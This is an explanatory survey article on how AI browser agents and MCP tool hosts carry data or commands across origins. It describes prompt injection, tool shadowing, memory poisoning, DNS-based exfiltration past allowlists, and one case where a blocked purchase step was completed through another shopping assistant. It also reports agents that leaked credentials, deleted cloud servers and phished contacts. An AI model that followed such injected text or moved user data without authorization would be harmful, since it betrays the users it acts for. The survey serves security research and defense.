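# Cross-origin violations by AI agents in browsers and MCP tool ecosystems

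## What an origin is, and when an agent violates the boundary between two

A cross-origin violation occurs when an AI agent transfers data or commands between two isolated domains, such as two websites or two tool servers, without the user's authorization. Browsers isolate websites so that a page from one site cannot read a user's email on another. An AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user can reach both sites, so someone who controls text on one can sometimes get the agent to carry data or commands to the other. Applications that connect an AI model to several outside tool servers have the same problem.

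### Origins and the same-origin policy

An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address, taken together. The scheme is the part before the colon, such as `http` or its encrypted version `https`. The host name identifies the server, and the port is a number that picks out one service on it; when an address omits the port, the browser fills in a default (80 for `http`, 443 for `https`). Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, work through the comparison for a page at `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

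| Other address | What differs | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | only the path, which does not count | yes |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | scheme, and with it the default port | no |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | port | no |

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines the term, explains why the definition is so strict. If the scheme did not count, an attacker who tampered with a site's unencrypted pages could use them to attack its encrypted ones. The full host name counts because a university may let students publish pages at `example.edu` while it keeps grades at `grades.example.edu`. The origin is still a crude unit, because all the students at `example.edu` share one origin whether or not they trust each other.

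The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin from reading or changing content from another. The browser labels a page's scripts with the page's origin, labels data in the same way, and lets a script access data only if the labels match. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read the bank page in the next tab, or the cookies that keep the user logged in there. It also cannot read the bank's page by embedding it in an iframe, which displays one page inside another.

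Barth explains that browsers generally stop a page from reading from another origin but let it send requests there, because blocking every cross-origin request would break hyperlinks.

A person who copies an account number from a bank's page and pastes it into another site also moves data across origins. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a violation because the user makes the transfer knowingly and by hand, and so authorizes it. The policy is meant to stop transfers that software makes without the user's involvement.

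### Agents, prompt injection and MCP

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and may click, type and navigate for the user. An agentic browser has such an agent built in or added by an extension. Examples are ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Chrome with Gemini. The user types a request into a side panel, and the agent reads the current page, picks an action, checks the result and continues until it judges the task finished.

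Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a page or other content and wrongly follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably distinguish which to follow. The attacker does not need to own the page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, third-party iframes and user reviews as places where such text can appear.

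The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside servers that offer tools, such as one that searches a mailbox. The application that runs the model and holds these connections is the MCP host. Each server supplies tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these descriptions enter the model's context before any tool runs and influence which tool the model picks and what it passes to that tool. A malicious server can thus put text in front of the model even if the model never calls its tools.

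### Why the old rule misses the agent

The same-origin policy compares the origin of a script with the origin of the data it tries to read. An agent has no single origin to compare, because it belongs to the browser or to an extension with permission for many sites. It reads pages with the user's access. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven agentic browsers, and in every one the agent got the page as personalized for the user, though ChatGPT Atlas in its "Agent Mode" needed a logged-in setting first. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits attacked products that automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests.

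An agentic browser also keeps a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses, so a card number from one page may still be in the model's context when the agent fills in a form on the next. The same-origin check doesn't catch this transfer, because no script has requested anything across origins and the browser handles the text much as if the user had typed it.

Restricting the agent to one site would restore the boundary but prevent many of the tasks people want agents for. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that when an agent keeps its cross-origin access, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

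Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, and had "no way to keep them apart".

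An agent that reads a stranger's comment on a forum and then uses the user's mailbox access to follow instructions in it fits the description well. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to such an agent. He wanted programs to use capabilities, tokens that both name a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would have written its debugging output with a token from the user, and the user had none for the billing file. This works only if the program can tell, at each step, on whose behalf it is acting. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code served whom, but nobody can reliably tell whose instructions a language model is following once it has read the request and the comment in one context. Trail of Bits treats it as impossible to determine which of several origins influenced a model's output.

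### The definition

A cross-origin violation occurs when three conditions hold together:

1. **Access.** The agent can read or act on both sides of a boundary between two domains.
2. **Crossing.** Data or a command passes through the agent from one domain to the other.
3. **No authorization.** The user did not authorize that crossing.

The domain that data comes from is the source, and the domain it is written or sent to is the sink.

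A cross-origin violation doesn't require an attacker. Wang and colleagues call a violation "passive" when the agent commits it by mistake on clean pages, and "proactive" when someone has planted instructions on the sink page. Conversely, a prompt injection can succeed without causing a cross-origin violation. Trail of Bits got an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon by planting a false history in a document. This misinformed the user, but no second site gained or received anything.

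The definition also excludes one version of another Trail of Bits attack, and this exclusion is harder to accept. The firm sent a user a malicious Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and passed them to the attacker. One possible route was the Instagram chat itself, in which case the source and sink have the same origin and the event falls outside the definition. The victim still loses the same data as if it had gone to a foreign server. As in the `example.edu` problem, origins separate sites but not users of the same site, and many attackers use the same site as their victims.

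Roesner and Kohlbrenner divide violations into two kinds. In cross-origin data theft, the attacker's origin uses the agent to fetch information from another origin and bring it back. In cross-origin action forgery, it uses the agent to act on the other origin, such as by filling out and submitting a form. Theft requires a way to read the source and a way to send the result out, and opening a web address that contains the data is enough to send it. Forgery needs no return path, and one participant in the standards-body session behind W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) compared it to an attack that changes someone's router settings, where the attacker needs neither a response nor any of the victim's data.

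Both kinds resemble older web attacks. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page of the victim site, where it runs with that site's authority and so passes the origin check. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached, and the site treats the request as the user's own. Trail of Bits calls its agent attacks functionally identical to these, which is fair for their effects, but the mechanisms differ in ways that matter for defense. An XSS script has to get into the victim site, whereas an attacker can inject a sentence into an unrelated page and use the agent's access to any site where the user is logged in. A CSRF attacker generally cannot read the other site's pages, so sites put an unpredictable value in their own forms, which a forged request will lack. An agent can open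 the real form and submit it with that value included. It can also read the reply, so one injection can forge an action and then steal data.

### Three cases

Parker uses the example of a user asking an agent to put the ingredients from a recipe site into a shop's cart to show why agents must work across sites. The agent has access to both sites and moves data between them, so whether this is a violation depends on authorization. The user gave that authorization by naming the data and where it should go, so there is no violation. But the permission is narrow. If the agent also copied the user's email address from the recipe account into the shop's newsletter box, that transfer would be a violation, even though the rest of the task is legitimate. The shop might also use its page to steer the agent toward a more expensive brand of flour. A participant in the W3C session raised this sort of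 case, in which a price is modestly inflated but stays within any limit the user set. This may well be manipulation, but it is not a cross-origin violation, because the shop has only influenced a purchase at the shop and the crossing condition is not met.

In the second case, a user asks the agent to summarize a page that embeds a private page from another origin in an iframe. If the summary appears only in the agent's side panel, neither site has received anything from the other, so the crossing condition is not met. Wang and colleagues consider a version in which the user also asks the agent to write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The agent summarizes everything it can see and so writes private text into a page of a different origin. They count this as a passive violation because the user never asked for a transfer across origins.

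Whether this transfer is a violation depends on whether the user authorized it, which is unclear. The user asked for a summary of the page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner observe that a user may expect a summary to include embedded content. The transfer is arguably authorized if it only has to fall within the wording of the request, but not if the user has to know what would go where, since a person looking at the screen often cannot see where one origin ends and another begins. The second reading seems better, because copying by hand is acceptable only when the user knows what is being copied and where. Private pages seldom appear in iframes on modern sites because of limits on framing and cookies, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry more about the reverse case, where an embedded ad takes content from the page around it.

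In the third case, the user has had the agent handle payment details on one site and then asks it to do something harmless on a forum. An attacker's comment on the forum asks for data from the earlier site, and the agent posts the payment details in reply. Access and crossing are both present, and authorization is plainly missing, because the instruction came from the attacker and the user's earlier permission covered a purchase. Authorization is in doubt only if the user has delegated the choice of what to do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested agents with a request to do whatever the page instructed. A user who makes that request has authorized something, but hardly every transfer a stranger might ask for.

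### Where the framing comes from

At the W3C session on 12 November 2025, a participant cited Site Isolation as a model for protecting agents and asked whether agents could be limited to actions related to the user's original prompt. That limit would allow the shopping errand and block the forum comment, but it would not settle the iframe case. Another participant objected that any bounds would still include things outside the user's goals.

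Site Isolation enforces the same-origin policy at the level of operating-system processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues explain in *Site Isolation is Dead* that the browser gives each website its own renderer process, the program that draws the page and runs its scripts. This is meant to stop an attacker who takes over one such process through a software bug from reaching other sites' data. On 8 December 2025, Parker of Chrome's security team wrote that a compromised agent free to interact with arbitrary sites can create "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". The processes stay separate, but the data travels through an agent that has permission to see both sides. Lee and colleagues study a stricter case, in which the attacker has already taken over a renderer process and uses it to send forged instructions to the agent.

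In January 2026, Trail of Bits called for extending the same-origin policy to agents. Studies by Roesner and Kohlbrenner in April and by Wang and colleagues in June made the idea testable.

The term is also used for MCP. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list "cross-origin violation" among 49 attacks in their April 2026 taxonomy, and credit the definition to a December 2025 survey by Gaire and colleagues. In their example, a malicious weather server plants a hidden prompt that makes the model extract private emails through a Gmail server. Their definition is narrower than the three conditions above because it requires a malicious server, which excludes accidents. "Origin" is also looser here, since it refers to the provider that runs a server rather than to a scheme, host and port. They attribute the problem to MCP's lack of a native same-origin policy. Browsers have such a policy and still enforce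 it against scripts, but a browser agent gets around it.

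## How browser agents carry data from one website to another

A browser agent can pick up another site's data from a page embedded in the one it is reading, another open tab, its record of pages it read earlier, or a page it opens itself with the user's login cookies. To steal that data, an attacker also needs a way to send it out and, usually, an injected instruction.

Trail of Bits sorts these movements into four classes. Each describes something entering or leaving the chat context, the conversation and stored state that the model uses.

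| Class | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent fetches a web page or a PDF |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads a page where the user is logged in |
| Reverse context in | Something from the chat context changes a website or the browser's own records | The agent logs the user in to an account |
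| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the data |

An attacker who combines injection with "context out" can leak whatever the chat already contains. If "context in" is also available, the attacker can first have the agent fetch private data.

It is hard to stop data from leaving an agent's context ("context out"). Trail of Bits bypassed a list of approved domains by having the agent look up a nonexistent subdomain of an approved site, with the data in the subdomain's name. The browser sends that name to a DNS server to find its address, and anyone who can watch unencrypted DNS traffic can read it.

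### Embedded pages

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026, using pages about a fictional Alice. The outer page said that Alice likes cats, and an iframe from another domain said that she likes horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the iframe. They used similar pages to test whether the agent could read other tabs and past chats. Another page contained plain instructions to type words into two boxes, and the researchers told the agent to take any actions the page specified. They repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats.

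| Agent | Reads cross-origin iframe | Reads cross-origin tab | Uses past chats across tabs | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, otherwise | no | through chat memory | yes | with permission | with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | no | yes | no |
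| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no | no |

Some of the "no" entries are firmer than others. Firefox sends the model only the outer page's text, so no prompt can make the model repeat iframe text, which it never receives. Atlas outside Agent Mode sometimes included iframe text in early trials and later stopped, which suggests that a guardrail in the model was blocking it. An attacker may find a prompt that gets past such a guardrail.

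In the simplest attack, the attacker's page embeds a private page in a frame, and the user asks the agent for a summary. The agent reads both pages and follows an injected instruction to put the summary into a form on the attacker's page. The form then submits itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode with a simplified injection. Limits on framing and cookies usually prevent it, because the private site blocks framing or shows a logged-out page.

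The theft also worked on Atlas in the opposite direction, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. Limits on framing and cookies don't prevent this, because the user opened the outer page normally and is logged in to it. The attacker only needs to get an ad or other embedded content onto a page that shows private information. The stolen data can include text the user has typed but not submitted. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the screen showed as dots.

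Roesner and Kohlbrenner found only the preconditions for a cross-origin violation in Gemini, Claude and Comet. These agents read the iframe and could type into a page, but they refused to act on the page's instructions. The researchers did not try to develop strong prompt injections, so the refusals are weak evidence of safety.

### Other open tabs

Only Copilot in Edge read a tab from another origin without the user's permission. It could not type into pages, so no browser in the study could both read tabs without permission and write the data elsewhere. Gemini and Claude could read tabs and write the data elsewhere once the user had added the tabs to the request, for example to compare two offers. That permission covers reading the tabs but doesn't specify where the agent may send the data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe theft across tabs as possible but demonstrated only the attacks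 that use iframes.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in Agent Mode did not read a second tab. This seems to conflict with Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* (2026), which describes Atlas as moving between tabs without trouble. The two tests probably measured different things. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked about a tab in the background, whereas Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, had the agent navigate from one tab to the next. An agent that cannot read a background tab could still switch to that tab and read it then.

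### The agent's record of earlier pages

Near the end of the Washington experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice likes, drawing on pages and conversations from earlier tests. An attacker can steal private data this way only if the agent has handled the data, still has access to it, and then reads the attacker's text on a page where the agent can write.

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, the benchmark they published in June 2026, to measure how often this happens. The agent does a task involving private information on a source page, then an unrelated task on a sink page from another origin. The sink page contains a planted request for that information. The benchmark has ten source categories, including banking, email and pharmacies, and five sink categories: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations that GPT-5.4 generated. For each model,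 the researchers ran all 50 pairings 100 times on three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand.

They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the injection requested. Partial and paraphrased leaks didn't count, which makes the rates conservative. But they also matched each injection to the information in the preceding task, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the visitor had been doing or ask in vaguer terms.

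Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet wrote the data into Google Forms in 87 of 90 runs across three models, though it had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's plain instructions a few months earlier.

Leak rates depend heavily on the sink. With handwritten injections, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit at rates from 0.03 to 0.42, depending on the source category, and to Google Forms at rates from 0.81 to 1.00. One possible explanation is that the attacker owns the Google Form and can write all of it, but can only add a post or comment on Reddit.

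Control may explain part of the gap, but other results don't fit this explanation well. An attacker on GitHub can also only post, yet the same browser and model leaked data there at rates from 0.57 to 0.85 for eight of the ten source categories. SeeAct with GPT-5.4-mini instead leaked more often to Reddit than to Google Forms for nine source categories and equally often for the tenth. The wording of the injection also matters when control stays the same. BrowserOS's Reddit rates with GPT-5.4 rose to between 0.31 and 0.73 when Wang and colleagues had another model refine the injections over repeated trials.

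A better guess is that the rate depends on how natural the leak looks on the page. People fill in forms to hand over information, so a field for a booking number looks like part of the task, while posting the number in a public thread looks odd. The GitHub injections could imitate instructions for handling an issue, which would also fit this explanation. But Wang and colleagues did not vary control and naturalness separately, so it remains a guess.

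In tests without an attacker, BrowserOS committed no violations when it visited the source and sink pages in turn. When the source page was in an iframe on the sink page, the violation rate was 1.00 for all three models and all nine pairings tested. The difference comes from what the user asked for. The iframe tests used requests such as summarizing a page into its own text box, so an agent that followed the request as worded moved the private text across, arguably with the user's authorization. In the sequential tests, the second task didn't need the earlier data, and nothing prompted the agent to bring it up. The 1.00 rate therefore doesn't estimate how often agents leak data by accident in ordinary browsing.

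An attacker can also plant false information in the agent's memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this memory poisoning. It needs no injection, because the attacker's page only has to contain a false claim that the agent reads and saves. In their example, the user visits a phishing site that imitates a bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognize the site as phishing, but when the user later asks for the bank's number, it may still take the false one from memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that Atlas, Gemini and Comet mix information from different sites in this way, but they did not run the attack. The attack becomes a cross-origin violation only when the agent acts on the false information at another site.

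Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes attacks in which a single click, by the user or the agent, let an attacker plant false entries in the browser's history. The agent later treated these entries as facts about the user. Gemini then deleted servers from the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The false entries stay until the user clears the history.

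### Pages the agent opens with the user's cookies

In Trail of Bits' cross-site leak, the user asks the agent to summarize a document that contains an injection. The injection directs the agent to load a page from another service where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the service returns the private version of the page. The agent extracts a name from it and opens a web address that contains the name.

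The attack requires only a user who is logged in to the service, an agent that shares the browser's cookies, and some way to send a request. It works even if the private page is not open and the user has never used the agent on that service. Framing rules do not prevent it, because the agent loads the page directly rather than inside another page.

Trail of Bits also extracted a user's location without opening a private page. The agent searched for nearby restaurants, and the personalized results revealed the city. In another attack, the agent opened a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

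Trail of Bits showed that the route worked on several browsers, but it does not report success rates or name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

### Commands instead of data

An agent that can act on a second site can also forge actions there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet all had the capabilities such an attack requires. They single out Claude for Chrome, an extension with permission for every site, because it can run JavaScript in any page or iframe. In their demonstration, instructions in an iframe led Claude to rewrite part of the surrounding page from a different origin. Claude did this only after the user confirmed it, so the demonstration shows that the agent has this ability but is not a working attack.

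OpenAI declined the Washington report because the report did not include a complete prompt injection attack. But Zenity Labs had reported complete attacks on Atlas to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, before the Washington tests began, and published them in August.

Zenity Labs calls its technique intent collision. The attacker writes a page that makes malicious steps look like part of the user's task, and the agent merges the two into one plan. This is still prompt injection, but the planted text extends the user's task instead of telling the agent to abandon it.

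In one attack, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A planted comment led the agent to the attacker's site, and instructions there directed it to WhatsApp, where it sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account. In another attack, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button, which its code does not let it press. Zenity Labs could not get past this limit in a couple of days of trying, so it had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. Four other safeguards relied on a model to judge whether something looked wrong, and all four failed.

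Zenity also attacked Claude in Chrome with a single email. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent leaked the user's Gmail, shared the entire Google Drive, and helped take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

Unlike these long chains, injections that needed several actions failed when Lee and colleagues tested them on BrowserOS and on Nanobrowser, an extension that turns Chrome into an agentic browser. Injections that asked the agent only to open one web address succeeded 89% of the time on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser. Lee and colleagues generated their injections with an existing tool, whereas Zenity Labs adapted its pages to Atlas's particular defenses, so the failures are weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do. Zenity did not report success rates for its demonstrations, and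 it sells protection against such attacks.

### Forging the user's own prompt

In a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee and colleagues studied two open-source browsers and seven extensions. In these products, the panel where the user types a request passes it to a trusted background process as an internal message, and the products did not check who had sent the message. An attacker who has taken over the process that draws a malicious page can therefore forge a message, which the agent treats as a request from the user. The paper's main attacks work this way, so they do not depend on the model mistaking page text for an instruction.

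This attack worked on eight of the nine products and let the attacker read content from other sites. The exception, WebPilot, could do little more than summarize pages. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a conference submission site where the victim was logged in, downloaded the victim's paper and sent its abstract to the attacker. A related attack read the agent's stored data directly and exposed the chat histories of five products. Those histories can contain text from any site the agent has read.

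To take over the page's process, the attacker needs a bug that corrupts the browser's memory. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an older version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. They found that Chrome had, on average, at least one bug every two months from 2023 to 2025 that would have let an attacker run code in such a process. The attacker would normally need a second bug to reach other sites, but doesn't need one if an agent is installed.

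A malicious extension can give an attacker a similar position without a memory bug. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes BragJack, a demonstration by researcher Gal Weizman. In it, an extension the user has already installed redirects traffic so that it can supply the agent's entire instructions. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome as affected.

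### What vendors have changed

Vendors have mostly fixed faults that they could locate in ordinary code. Google and Microsoft patched BragJack, according to Trent. BrowserOS fixed the problems that Lee and colleagues reported, but then redesigned the browser so that the panel sends prompts to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker's web page could send forged prompts to that server too, and that this attack didn't need a memory bug. The other vendors had not responded when Lee and colleagues wrote their paper.

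In Zenity's first attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser, a calendar invitation led the agent to read local files and take over the user's password manager. Perplexity fixed the underlying fault before Zenity announced the attacks in March 2026. Perplexity also blocked the agent's access to local files, but Zenity then got around the block twice.

The attacks that rely on prompt injection have proved harder to fix. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied by publication. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity Labs' report on 17 February 2026, but in August SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome remained unpatched. Zenity Labs does not blame OpenAI for this, arguing that an agentic browser's job is to read content and act on it, so there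 is no single fault to repair.

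## How a malicious MCP server steers a trusted server's tools

An MCP host puts the tool descriptions of every connected server into one model context, so a malicious server can use its own tool descriptions to change how the model calls another server's tools.

### A weather server that redirects mail

Suppose a user connects a trusted mail server and a malicious weather server. The host connects to each and requests its list of tools. The mail server offers a tool for sending mail, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. The weather server offers a forecast tool with a field for the city. The forecast tool's description explains how to request a forecast, then adds a false technical rule that all mail must go to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker.

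The host puts both servers' tool descriptions into the model's context. When the user asks the agent to email a contract to Dana, the model follows the false rule in the malicious server's description and enters the attacker's address as the recipient. The host passes this call to the mail server over the mail server's own connection. The mail server sends the message because the request is well formed, comes from a trusted host, and has a working address. It can't check the recipient against the one the user named because it never receives the conversation.

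This is tool shadowing, and it meets all three conditions for a cross-origin violation. The agent has access to both servers, it carries a command from the weather server to the mail server, and the user did not authorize that command. The attacker could also change the message's content instead of its recipient, for example by replacing the bank details in an invoice.

The attack works even if the model never calls the forecast tool, because the false rule enters the context with the tool's description. A user who never asks about the weather is just as exposed, and the log of tool calls shows only the trusted mail tool.

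Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the attack in April 2025. The firm connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a trusted mail server and to a malicious server whose only tool supposedly added numbers. Cursor's agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had explicitly named another recipient. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the tool call. Invariant Labs did not report how often the attack succeeds.

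### What separate connections keep apart

The current MCP specification, released on 28 July 2026, contains an isolation principle. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation" or see into other servers. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server, so the weather server has no connection on which it could read the mail server's replies.

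The same document makes the host responsible for combining context from all these clients. The model needs the combined context to choose among tools and to use one server's results in a call to another. Once text from different servers is in that context, the separate connections it arrived over no longer isolate it.

The principle also restricts only what a server can read. In the mail example, the weather server reads nothing that belongs to the mail server, so the attack succeeds without breaking the principle. The principle also removes one possible check, since a mail server that could read the conversation might detect the wrong recipient. Giving every server the conversation would do more harm than good, so the host has to do the check. The document says that the host controls interactions between servers and enforces the boundaries, but it gives no rule for when text from one server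 may influence a call to another.

### Data sent to the malicious server as an argument

If the model does call the malicious tool, the tool's input fields can carry data to the malicious server. In another Invariant Labs experiment, the number-adding tool had an extra text field, and the tool's description told the model to fill it with the contents of private files. Cursor's agent supplied the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other MCP servers. The agent read these files from the user's disk, so no second server was involved.

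*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious weather server used a bank server's tools to steal a user's balance. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines to an example weather server from Anthropic's documentation and connected it to Claude Desktop alongside a server for Monzo, a British bank. The weather server offered a prompt template, a ready-made request that the user can choose to run. The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for budget-conscious weather advice, such as whether to take a taxi in the rain. The agent fetched the balance of £1,469.36 from the bank server, then passed it to a weather-server tool that sent it to an outside web address.

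Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent the balance out, so it is less clear than in the mail example whether the third condition is met. By clicking "allow", a user would have authorized the transfer if they understood that their balance was going to the weather server's operator, but not if they thought they were approving a step in a forecast. Croce and South assumed that people would click through, but one of them played the user, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often people would.

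### Instructions in a tool's output

An attacker doesn't need to run a server. In the main example in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), all three servers work as intended. A user asks for recent social media posts on some topic, and one of the posts the first server returns contains a prompt injection. The model follows it, reads a file of access keys through a file server and sends the contents to the attacker through a mail server.

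This attack needs a tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. To measure how common such tools are, Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers in three public listings. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and three reviewers checked its labels, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then ran these tools through real MCP hosts such as Cursor, planting fake secrets where they could. They confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 tools from 370 servers, or 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers collected.

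| Confirmed capability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends data out | 190 |

Nineteen tools had more than one capability, and two had all three.

These numbers count tools an attacker could use, not successful attacks. Each test prompt named the tool to run, so the test showed that the tool worked, not that an injection could get a model to use it. The count of tools that send data out is probably too low, because a tool that fetches any web address the model supplies can also leak data in that address. Zhao and colleagues put only six tools in both the fetching and the sending category.

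### Two thefts that fall outside the definition

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had started secretly copying every message to an address controlled by the package's author. The victims lost the same data as in the weather example, but this was not a cross-origin violation, because the user wanted the mail server to have the message and the agent delivered it with the right recipient. The theft happened afterward, in the server's own code, so even a perfect record of what the model read and which calls it made would not reveal it.

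The GitHub MCP attack, which Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, did go through the agent. An attacker posted an issue containing a prompt injection to a user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the user's private repositories and published details from them in the public one. The user had not authorized this, but the same GitHub server handled both reading and writing. If each server counts as a domain, nothing crossed a boundary, so the attack falls outside the definition.

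Excluding the GitHub attack is as uncomfortable as excluding the Instagram attack, where the attacker and the victim used the same site. A defense that only controls traffic between servers will not stop the GitHub attack. To stop it, the host would have to treat each repository as a separate domain.

### Web pages that offer tools

WebMCP, a proposed standard, brings tool descriptions into the browser by letting a web page offer tools to a browser agent (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A shop's page could register a checkout tool, and the agent would call it instead of looking for the right buttons. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft likens such a page to an MCP server that runs as a script in the browser. Chrome began a public trial with version 149, and Chromium developers estimated a full release in version 157.

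Unlike an ordinary MCP server, a WebMCP tool has an origin known to the browser, that of the page that registered it. By default, other sites and cross-origin iframes cannot see or call the tool, as Chrome for Developers explains in its advice to site owners. The site can use the `exposedTo` option to give specific origins access. An iframe from another origin also needs the embedding page's permission before it can register its own tools.

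These rules control which pages can use a tool, but not what an agent does after reading tools from several origins. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one participant worried about a bank that offers tools for making transactions. An attacker's page that couldn't call such a tool itself could still persuade the agent to call it, which the participant called "close enough to the SOP [same-origin policy] violation". Another pointed out that agents will mix tools from a page and its iframes, and that neither the page nor the iframes can prevent this.

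WebMCP's *security privacy questionnaire* acknowledges that an agent may carry state from one origin to another, with or without WebMCP. The corresponding section of the draft was still unwritten in June 2026. One of the draft's editors told the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposed web standards, that the problem needs a solution at another layer, because no web interface can stop an agent from reading someone's email and typing personal details into the wrong site. A reviewer replied that adding WebMCP to the web with these problems unresolved would make matters worse (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026). The editor is right that an agent can leak data through an ordinary form, but WebMCP also gives each site a text field that agents read to decide what to do, which attackers use in tool shadowing.

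In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models resist malicious tools on a page. They assumed that the attacker controls a third-party script that the page loads, such as an advertising script. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed (average) |
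|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a fake tool before the real one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Replace the real tool before its first use | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Describe an extra tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Hide that instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

Attacks that swap tools succeed most often because the model calls a tool with the expected name and has little sign that the attacker's code is running instead. These attacks usually broke the user's task, but Lee, Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fake tools they built, and a careful attacker could write fake tools that return normal results. Attacks that rely on tool descriptions are closer to tool shadowing, and their success depends heavily on the model. All the tests used a software stand-in for WebMCP rather than Chrome's own version, so success rates in Chrome may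 differ.

The origin rules do not address this threat. An advertising company's script runs with the origin of the page that loads it, so the browser treats the script's tools as the page's.

### Defenses and the attacks they answer

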